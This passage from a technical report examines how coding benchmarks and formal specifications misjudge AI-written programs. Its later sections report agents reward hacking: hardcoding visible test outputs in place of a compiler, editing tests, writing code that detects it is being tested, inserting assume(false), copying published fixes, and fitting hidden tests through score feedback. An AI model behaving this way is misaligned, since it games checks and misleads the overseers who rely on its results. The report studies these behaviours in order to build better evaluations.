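The 19.78 percent lies within the 11 to 31 percent range implied by Wang and colleagues' results, though their three agents were older. Both audits suggest that a substantial share of accepted patches were wrong. A more exact figure would require deciding what each vague issue meant, which often only the project's maintainers could do.

### Correct answers that fail

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of the tasks that OpenAI's models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that fails them may not lack the ability to solve them. These faulty tasks make up at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even though developers had screened it for this fault. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead,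 partly because the older tasks had appeared in models' training data.

In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and more realistic, and the best pass rate on them had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed the selection:

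- AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. They classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent.

The engineers formed their own opinions before they could read the automatic analysis, as Ghanem recommends. Their judgment is still the audit's only ground truth, and they sometimes disagreed with the agents about what was wrong with a task. Neither the engineers nor the agents reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the audit would miss any broken tasks among them.

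OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories, which lead to different errors:

| Category | What is wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the implementation that the instructions do not mention | False reject |
| Underspecified prompt | The instructions omit a requirement that a model could not reasonably infer | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests do not fully check the requested feature | False accept |
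| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False reject |

In one task, the model must write a function that converts table-of-contents entries to text. The instructions specify the output down to individual spaces, and their examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

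Models could pass 80.3 percent of the tasks even if about 30 percent were broken, because they can pass some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 65.9 percent of tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4 percent of the benchmark. Weak tests can explain some of these passes but not all, since low coverage was the fault the engineers chose most often for only 9.4 percent of the benchmark. In other cases, a model may have inferred the missing requirement from nearby code, guessed it or remembered the original project. The score therefore reflects luck and memory as well as ability, and correcting only the overly strict tests would not make it accurate.

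### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A project's maintainers know more about its purpose than any test suite can encode. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review AI-written patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

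Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. An acceptance rate of 34 percent, for example, would become 50 percent. The adjusted rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores. Roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

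This does not mean that half of them were wrong. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- The patch does not resolve the issue or contains a bug.
- It breaks other code.
- Its quality is poor, for example because it is too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two are false accepts, because a hidden test suite is not meant to check style, and a patch with clumsy code can do everything the issue asks. METR found all three kinds of problem. The Claude models improved mainly in code quality between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the last step METR studied. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Claude models on quality.

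The results for each project also suggest that weak tests don't explain the whole gap, which was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Yu, Cao and colleagues had exposed wrong patches on 80 percent of the Sphinx tasks but only 47 percent of the pytest tasks. If false accepts explained most of the gap, we would expect it to be larger for Sphinx than for pytest. Each of these two projects had only one reviewer, so the reviewers' personal standards may account for much of the difference.

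Some features of the study probably made the maintainers harsher or more lenient than usual. They could not run the projects' automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them not to object to patches that lacked new tests. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore does not present the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

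METR also looked for false rejects and found far fewer than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI chose the tasks that strong models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

Stronger models submit better solutions, so a larger share of the rejections they receive are wrong, as with the judges of Lean translations. The same faulty tests that hardly affect a comparison of weak models can therefore account for most of a strong model's apparent failures.

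## Experiments on writing specifications that reject wrong programs

A test suite checks only the inputs it contains, which let many wrong patches pass SWE-bench. A formal specification can cover every input, and a verifier can prove that a program meets it. But a specification can be so weak that wrong programs meet it, and a proof then shows very little. Several groups have therefore tested specifications by checking whether they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

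### How a verifier covers every input

A specification for a function usually has two parts. The precondition states what the function may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must be true of its result. Here is a leap-year function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  requires year >= 1583
  ensures leap ==> year % 4 == 0
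{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, where the arrow means "implies". The verifier substitutes the expression the function computes into the postcondition, without running the function. This gives the formula "for every year from 1583, if 4 divides the year, then 4 divides the year". An automatic solver then looks for a year that makes the formula false. If it proves there is none, the function meets the specification for every year the precondition allows.

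Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for system software. Developers write the conditions in Rust's own syntax and can add annotations that help the verifier find a proof (*VeruSAGE-Bench*, 2025). In Lean, the specification becomes a theorem about the function, and the author has to supply a proof for the kernel to check. According to *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Dafny needs less help from the author than Lean does, but its users have to trust a large solver, and such solvers have a history of bugs.

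Loops are harder because they can run any number of times. The author has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the example of a search for the first occurrence of a number k in a sorted list. The program moves two markers, `lo` and `hi`, towards each other. The invariant is that every item before `lo` is less than k, and every item from `hi` onwards is at least k. The proof has four parts:

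- At the start, no items lie before `lo` or from `hi` onwards, so the invariant holds.
- Each pass compares the middle item with k and moves one marker. Because the list is sorted, the invariant still holds.
- The markers get closer on every pass, so the loop ends.
- When the markers meet, the first k must be at that position if it is in the list at all.

The argument is the same for a list of five items and a list of five million.

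### Weak and complete specifications

The Dafny function above is the wrong leap-year function from the start of this report, and it passes verification. Its postcondition only requires that the year be divisible by 4 whenever the answer is true. A function that always answers "false" passes too, because it never gives the answer that the condition restricts. A two-way condition rejects both:

```dafny
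ensures leap <==> (year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
```

The divisible-by-4 function now fails at 1700, and the function that always answers "false" fails at 1584. The table compares four programs under this condition and two weaker ones.

| Program | If the answer is true, 4 divides the year | If the year is a Gregorian leap year, the answer is true | The answer is true exactly for Gregorian leap years |
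|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gregorian rule | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Divisible by 4 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Always false | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Always true | rejected | accepted | rejected |

The two weaker conditions together reject both constant programs but still accept the divisible-by-4 function, so having a condition for each direction is not enough to rule out every wrong program. Here, a specification is complete if it accepts all the right outputs and no others.

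Even with a complete postcondition, a precondition that is too strict can let wrong programs pass. If the precondition limits the year to between 1901 and 2099, the divisible-by-4 function passes again, because it makes no mistakes in that range. If no year can satisfy the precondition, every program passes. A precondition that is too loose can make a verifier reject correct programs, such as a binary search when the precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted.

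### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected 189 small programming tasks in Lean, with reference specifications and tests for judging the ones that models write. One task is to remove the item at position k from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k = 2, counting from 0, the right answer is 1, 2, 4, 5. The reference postcondition has three parts, and altering the right answer gives a wrong answer for each:

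| Part of the postcondition | Wrong answer that violates only this part |
|---|---|
| The result is one item shorter | 1, 2, 4 |
| Items before position k stay the same | 2, 2, 4, 5 |
| Later items move one place to the left | 1, 2, 4, 4 |

A specification that omits one of these parts accepts the wrong answer beside that part. Testing the specification only on right answers would never reveal the omission, because a weaker specification accepts all of them too.

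In these 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3 percent, but it completed only 4.9 percent of the proofs.

Ye and colleagues needed an expert's specification for every task. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by using Codeforces, a programming contest website where contestants can attack each other's solutions with difficult inputs, called hacks. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, a good precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid, the attacked program produces an output, and the site's checker determines whether the postcondition should accept it. The 581 tasks average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs each.

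A Verus specification is a logical statement and not ordinary code, so nobody can normally run it on an example. Agarwal and colleagues first had the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each case. When it could do neither, they translated the specification into a Rust function and ran that. A specification had to get every case right:

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and right outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
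|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted at least one incorrect case. The sample cases available to agents while they worked were all correct, so testing against them could not reveal that a specification was too weak. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent, largely because their specifications often did not compile.

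The failures were of three kinds:

- Some specifications left out a promise about the input. A verifier might then reject a correct program that relies on it.
- Some accepted wrong outputs, such as two numbers with a common factor in a task that ruled this out.
- Some rejected right outputs. In one task, Gemini wrote an overly complex condition about unions of intervals, while Opus succeeded with a simpler one.

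Lack of programming ability does not explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues found that, of 187 tasks for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it had solved 153 in Python. A program only has to produce a right answer for each valid input, but a specification also has to recognise invalid inputs and wrong answers.

Asking a model to review the specifications was a poor substitute for running them. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49. It may have repeated some of the misreadings that had caused its errors.

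### Separating bad specifications from weak provers

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores on much easier tasks. They had six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 functions in HumanEval. A model had to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts a right answer. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the best specifications, and 46 of the 164 (28 percent) passed every stage.

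Most of the difficulty seems to lie in the proofs. Experts had also written and reviewed a specification for each function, and the same model could complete the proofs for only 50 of those specifications. A score of 46 is therefore close to what very good specifications would have received. Yang and colleagues point out that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed attempt may be due to either the specification or the prover.

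Yang and colleagues also tested the specifications on wrong answers, which they produced by running mutants of the reference programs. Every specification that had accepted all the right answers passed this test too. They conclude that such specifications are usually precise, at least for simple programs. But the test was lenient, because a specification failed only if a model judged that it accepted a wrong answer and then proved it. A misjudgment or a failed proof therefore counted in the specification's favour. When Agarwal and colleagues ran specifications instead of attempting proofs, the wrong cases lowered every model's score.

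Mutants can also help to train models. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) introduces SpecCoder, a method for training models to write assertions inside a program. The invariant about `lo` and `hi` is one such assertion. The training favours assertions that hold when correct programs run and fail when faulty ones run. The assertion that `lo` is never negative would hold on correct runs of the search but catch few faults.

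SpecCoder improved the correctness of a model's assertions by up to 55.8 percent and their completeness by up to 358.1 percent. These are the largest relative gains, and if completeness is a percentage, a gain of 358.1 percent is possible only from a score below 22 percent. (Another 2026 system with the same name, described in *SpecCoder* (2026), trains models to analyse a task's requirements before coding, and judges the code by tests.)

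### Proving programs against a given specification

Other experiments supply the specification and ask models for a program and a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this "vericoding". They gave nine models thousands of such tasks, with five attempts at most of them:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
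| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The first column shows what a user could achieve by trying all nine models. Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at verifying existing Dafny programs rose in just over a year from 68 percent for one older model to 96 percent for all the new models combined. The best new model alone reached 89 percent.

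Some models tried to avoid the work by inserting `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a falsehood from which it can prove anything, or by replacing the postcondition with `true`. Automatic checks blocked both tricks. The supplied specifications were a larger problem. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language or from prose. The models had legitimately satisfied these specifications, which did not describe the intended tasks.

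Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflated the 2025 success rates and that differences between the tasks made the languages hard to compare. For *AlgoVeri*, experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. For some of the hardest algorithms, they also removed each condition in turn and confirmed that the remaining ones would allow something unintended. A specification for sorting, for example, must require the output to contain the same items as the input, or a program could return any sorted list.

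| Model and criterion | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, passed the verifier | 49% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, also implemented the requested algorithm | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, passed the verifier | 56% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, also implemented the requested algorithm | 40% | 25% | 8% |

A model judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm, and it rejected half of GPT-5.3 Codex's verified Lean solutions. Some of the rejected programs in the study had bypassed the proof with tricks like `assume`, while others were correct but used a simpler method than the one requested. Slow and fast sorting methods can both satisfy a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs, so a user who cares about speed has to specify it separately.

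Gemini had different difficulties in each language. In Dafny, it soon got past syntax errors and could work on the logic, and its success rate nearly tripled over 15 rounds of corrections. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors. In Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist.

Specialised systems can do far better than this. Zhao and colleagues cite an announcement by Harmonic that its system Aristotle completed 96.8 percent of the proofs in VERINA, where o3 had managed 4.9 percent. Harmonic also found errors in 10 percent of VERINA's specifications, although at least two of the benchmark's authors had reviewed each one. General-purpose models have also improved. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came months after *AlgoVeri*, so the rates in the table probably understate what current models can do.

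### Code and specification that imply each other

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect weak specifications without a reference or any tests. A verifier normally proves only that the code meets the specification. In this method, Dafny also tries to prove the reverse, that any output the specification allows is the output the code produces.

One example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with the postcondition that the result is at least a. The code meets this condition. But for a = 3 and b = 5, the code returns 5, while the condition also allows 3 or 100. The reverse proof, that any result the condition allows is the one the code returns, therefore fails. Adding that the result is at least b would rule out 3 but still allow 100. The specification also has to require that the result equals a or b.

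Many human-written specifications fail this test. An earlier review of 50 expert-written specifications from one Dafny benchmark found 5 that were faulty, and Zeng and colleagues found 9 more examples that were faulty or ambiguous. One of the specifications did not require an array to keep its length. Across three older benchmarks, between 43 and 76 percent of the examples passed.

A pair can fail even when its specification is good, because the verifier does not find the proof or because the task has several right answers. Suppose a user wants any position at which 20 occurs in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A good specification allows positions 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0), but a program returns only one of them, so the pair fails.

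A more serious weakness is that a pair can pass when both parts are wrong. If the generator believes that every fourth year is a leap year, it can write:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap <==> year % 4 == 0
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The two-way test requires proofs that the code meets the specification and that the specification allows only what the code returns. Both proofs succeed even though the function is wrong about 1900, because neither uses the user's request. Passing the test is therefore no better evidence that the request was read correctly than passing self-written tests.

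In the experiment, GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65 percent of a set of newly composed problems, with four attempts at each. This was the highest rate among the models in the main comparison, but many of the pairs matched because GPT-5 had simplified the problem, and they did not do what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76 percent of the tasks in an older, easier benchmark but none of the new ones.

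Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification into plain language for the user to check. For the function above, the translation would be "a year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 4", and a user who knows the calendar could spot the mistake. In the experiment another model took the user's place, so the check had the same problems that audits of mathematical statements found with back-translation.

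### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that benchmarks should have models prove their programs correct, mainly because a finite test suite leaves almost all inputs unchecked, however many tests it has. They also worry that models trained to do well on tests will write code that passes tests but may not be correct, and will not learn to write proofs.

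One of their examples is a fault in Java's standard binary search that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. To find the middle of a range, the program added the two ends and halved the sum. For very large arrays, the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold, and no test had used an array that large. A proof would have exposed the fault only if it had modelled the limited size of the computer's integers. Dafny would have accepted the same formula because its ordinary integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus checks for overflow.

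To measure the gap between tests and proofs, Amrollahi and colleagues had two models write programs for given Lean specifications and then try to prove each one either correct or incorrect. On VERINA's 189 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had these results:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 |
| Failed the tests | 10 |
| Passed the tests, and the model proved it correct | 29 |
| Passed the tests, and the model proved it incorrect | 0 |
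| Passed the tests, but the model proved neither | 113 |

This is weak evidence against tests, since the model proved no accepted program wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the 113 are probably correct, but reply that users still have no machine-checked reason to trust them. That is true, but the number measures the prover's ability more than the quality of the tests. Aristotle's result on the same benchmark suggests that a better prover would reduce it sharply.

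The other evidence is six real bugs from projects in SWE-bench. The faulty code passed the project's tests in each case, but a Lean specification rejects it and accepts the repaired version. The specifications have a median length of 28 lines. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the rearrangements of a sequence in which no item keeps its place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the original. Given the sequence (1, 0), it accepted (1, 0) itself, because both items differ from those in the sorted copy, (0, 1).

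The specification requires that every accepted candidate differ from the original in every position. It doesn't say which candidates must be accepted, so a filter that rejects every candidate would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues point this out and say that they deliberately targeted only the known bug. But once somebody knows the bug, a single test with the sequence 1, 0 also catches it. Unlike that test, the specification covers every sequence, so it might catch a different mistake later. The six cases, chosen from about twenty attempts, do not show that somebody would have written the right specification before finding the bug.

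Proofs may only move the difficulty from the program to the specification, an objection that Amrollahi and colleagues largely accept. They consider kernel bugs rare, though this is less reassuring after the discoveries of 2026, and think the real danger is a specification that misses the user's intent. They therefore have experts review each specification once, when building the benchmark, so that every later model benefits. They also think a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended behaviour directly. Reviewers may disagree about whether that behaviour is right, but not about what the specification means.

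Expert review helps, but experts missed the errors in VERINA and in the older Dafny benchmarks. An error in a shared specification affects every model evaluated against it, and a stronger prover can't correct the error. Specifications for ordinary software are harder to get right, because a project may need a new one for every feature and has no benchmark team to review it. Specification errors have since caused bugs in verified software.

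Proofs are still worth having when the specification is much simpler than the program. The condition for a sorted list stays the same however complicated the sorting method is, so a reviewer can study a few lines instead of hundreds. Tests can then check those lines. For example, a test can show that the weak leap-year postcondition accepts "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. Once someone fixes the postcondition, a proof can establish that the program meets it for every year, including those nobody tested.

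## Experiments with models that can see or reach the tests

A coding agent usually runs tests while it works and keeps editing until they pass. A test suite that catches most faults in programs written without it may therefore catch far fewer in programs that an agent has edited to pass it.

### A second suite that the agent never sees

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser with about 1,500 lines of reference code to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite. The visible tests, 59 per task on average, check features one at a time, while the held-back tests, 93 per task on average, combine them. For a database, the visible tests separately cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-back test may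 need all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, so a correct program passes both suites.

The result for each program is a gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-back tests passed

Agents running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models passed nearly all the visible tests. But the Claude agent's scores on visible and hidden tests differed by an average of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method for choosing which version of the program to develop further. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000.

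The abstract of *SpecBench* gives the growth as 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives it as 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor for any particular project.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one clear case, an agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table instead of writing a C compiler. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-back ones. The search method kept the table because it scored higher on the visible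 tests.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-back ones. It is unclear how much the visible tests contributed to such failures, because no agent worked without them and the held-back tests are harder. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built for another project, without any of these tests, still scored 14.5 points lower on the held-back tests than on the visible ones. It accepted many invalid programs, a mistake that only the held-back tests checked for.

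Showing the agents additional tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems so that they contradicted the task descriptions. In some versions, one expected result was wrong, as if a task asked for the Gregorian leap-year rule and a test treated 1900 as a leap year. In others, the original test stayed and a second test required a different result for the same input. Models were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Since no honest program could pass, a model that passed had taken a shortcut.

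On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result, the models passed at these rates:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the equivalent contest problems. Some models edited the tests, as the Claude models usually did. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested and behaved differently.

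The rates depended heavily on the instructions and the set-up. These results are for tasks with two contradictory tests:

| Change | Models and tasks | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
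| A way to stop and ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero for every model tested this way, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it cannot stop a model from writing code that treats the tested inputs as special cases.

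These percentages do not measure how often models take shortcuts on ordinary tasks, where they can also succeed honestly. A pass also does not always show that the model intended to deceive. Opus 4.1 justified one of its changes as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the shortcuts on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

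For newer models, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives rates of "unearned passes" on benchmarks that models can pass honestly. On SWE-bench Pro, the rate was 28 percent for GPT-5.1 Codex, 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It was zero for Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but those samples were too small to rule out true rates of 7 to 10 percent.

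METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated much more on METR's own software tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the rate was the highest for any publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is counted. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

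### Refining code against a model's own tests

Bug reports rarely come with a test, so many repair systems have a model write one and then revise the code until it passes. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, tried this on 449 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A model first wrote a patch and a test separately. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either of them for up to 15 rounds. The benchmark's own tests then showed how many of the passing patches were wrong:

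| Patches | Passed the model's test | Of these, failed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude, passed only after revision | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o, first version | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, passed only after revision | 22 | 13 (59%) |

The first versions cannot have been overfitted to a test that played no part in writing them, although Ahmed and colleagues call all these failures overfitting. Weak tests and shared misreadings better explain those first failures. Fitting to the test could explain part of the much higher rate after revision, but those tasks were probably also harder, since the first attempt had failed. For Claude, revision produced eight patches that passed the benchmark's tests. One of those tasks already had a correct patch, and revision broke correct patches for two other tasks, so the net gain was five tasks.

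The researchers also revealed the benchmark's hidden tests for the bug fix and let the models revise their patches against them. Of the patches that passed these tests, 5.8 percent of Claude's and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's broke something else in the program. These lower rates aren't comparable to the 22 and 33 percent above, because once the models had seen the tests for the fix, only the project's older tests remained as a separate check, and those cover other features. A patch that worked only for the revealed inputs would have counted as a success. Even with the tests revealed, Claude resolved only 14 more tasks.

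### Published solutions to hidden tests

Even when the tests are hidden, the solution may be public. SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs that developers have already fixed, and the simplest leak is a bug report that contains the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that a GPT-4 agent had written and that had passed the tests. For 82 of them, or 33 percent, the solution was already in the report or its comments.

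Models can also remember solutions from training. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled the name from a later version of Django.

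Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much this familiarity raises scores. They disguised each project by renaming its files and functions, rewording the bug report, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it does. The scores of four models on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so it probably does not make the tasks much harder. The fall does not show that the models had memorised the fixes, because the disguise could also hinder a model that knew the project's code well but had never seen the fix.

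An agent with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57 percent of them and in the project's stored history in 9 percent. It had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

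Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Scores fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 (from 87.1 to 73.0) | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 20.7 (from 74.7 to 54.0) | 7.5 |

GPT models generally lost less. The losses are much smaller than the 63 percent would suggest. If Opus 4.8 Max still did as well on the tasks it had not looked up, it must have solved about three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without help. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which a frontier model had copied published solutions for 351 tasks and 237 of its successes held up after they blocked GitHub. Agents evidently look up many answers that they could work out themselves.

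Telling agents not to cheat does not reliably stop them. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs, and in one experiment it prohibited cheating but left internet access open. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly for looking up source code. Behaviour varies between models here too. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 5 percent of its attempts contacted sites that host code.

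Leaks can also distort training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, evaluators at the AI company Poolside describe a model whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20 percent over a weekend because it had learned to find the solutions in the projects' stored history. Its new score, about 64 percent, would have put it first on the public leaderboard.

### What a score gives away

A grader can leak information without showing a test or an answer. Suppose a hidden suite contains 20 yes-or-no questions, and the generator knows the questions but none of the answers. If the grader says only whether all 20 answers are right, the generator has to guess, and it needs about half a million attempts on average. If the grader reports the number of right answers, 21 submissions are enough:

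- The generator answers "yes" to everything and notes the score.
- It changes one answer to "no". If the score rises, "no" is right, and if the score falls, "yes" is right.
- It does the same for 18 more questions, one at a time. The first score then gives the answer to the last question.
- The 21st submission is completely correct.

A generator can exploit this without planning to. If it keeps every edit that raises the score and undoes the rest, it gradually fits the program to the hidden tests. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less, but enough attempts will still get a wrong program accepted, as with the 500 wrong candidates in the earlier calculation.

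In a variant of their experiment, Ahmed and colleagues told the models only that their patch had not passed, without showing them the test or any diagnostic information. Of the patches that eventually passed that test, 8 of Claude's 14 (57 percent) and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 (69 percent) failed the benchmark's tests. These rates are close to those for models that could read the test, though the samples are tiny.

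An earlier study, reprinted in *SpecBench*, followed agents through 100 rounds of scoring as they tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The public score measured each program by itself, and a private score measured how fast an AI model trained with the program built in. After 10 rounds, the share of tasks with a better public score exceeded the share with a better private score by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 rounds, the gap was 57.8 points. Some of the gap may have arisen without cheating, since a program can become faster but take up too little of the total training time to matter.

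### What the defences cost

A model cannot have memorized the fix for a task if nobody had written that fix when its training ended. Fresh tasks lose this protection once a newer model trains on them, so evaluators have to keep collecting more. Chen and colleagues add that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. Privately written tasks stay useful longer, but OpenAI calls that approach "resource-intensive", and outsiders cannot audit the hidden tests. Evaluators can also disguise old tasks, but agents then need many more steps to navigate the code.

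Hiding tests deprives an honest agent of useful feedback, which is why it lowered performance in *ImpossibleBench*. Sion and April propose a compromise in which the verifier gives the agent one failing input and the requirement the program violated, but not the test code or a fix, and limits the number of rounds. Each round still reveals one case. A final test suite that nobody has used before would avoid this problem, but each use makes it less fresh, and writing good tests takes a lot of work.

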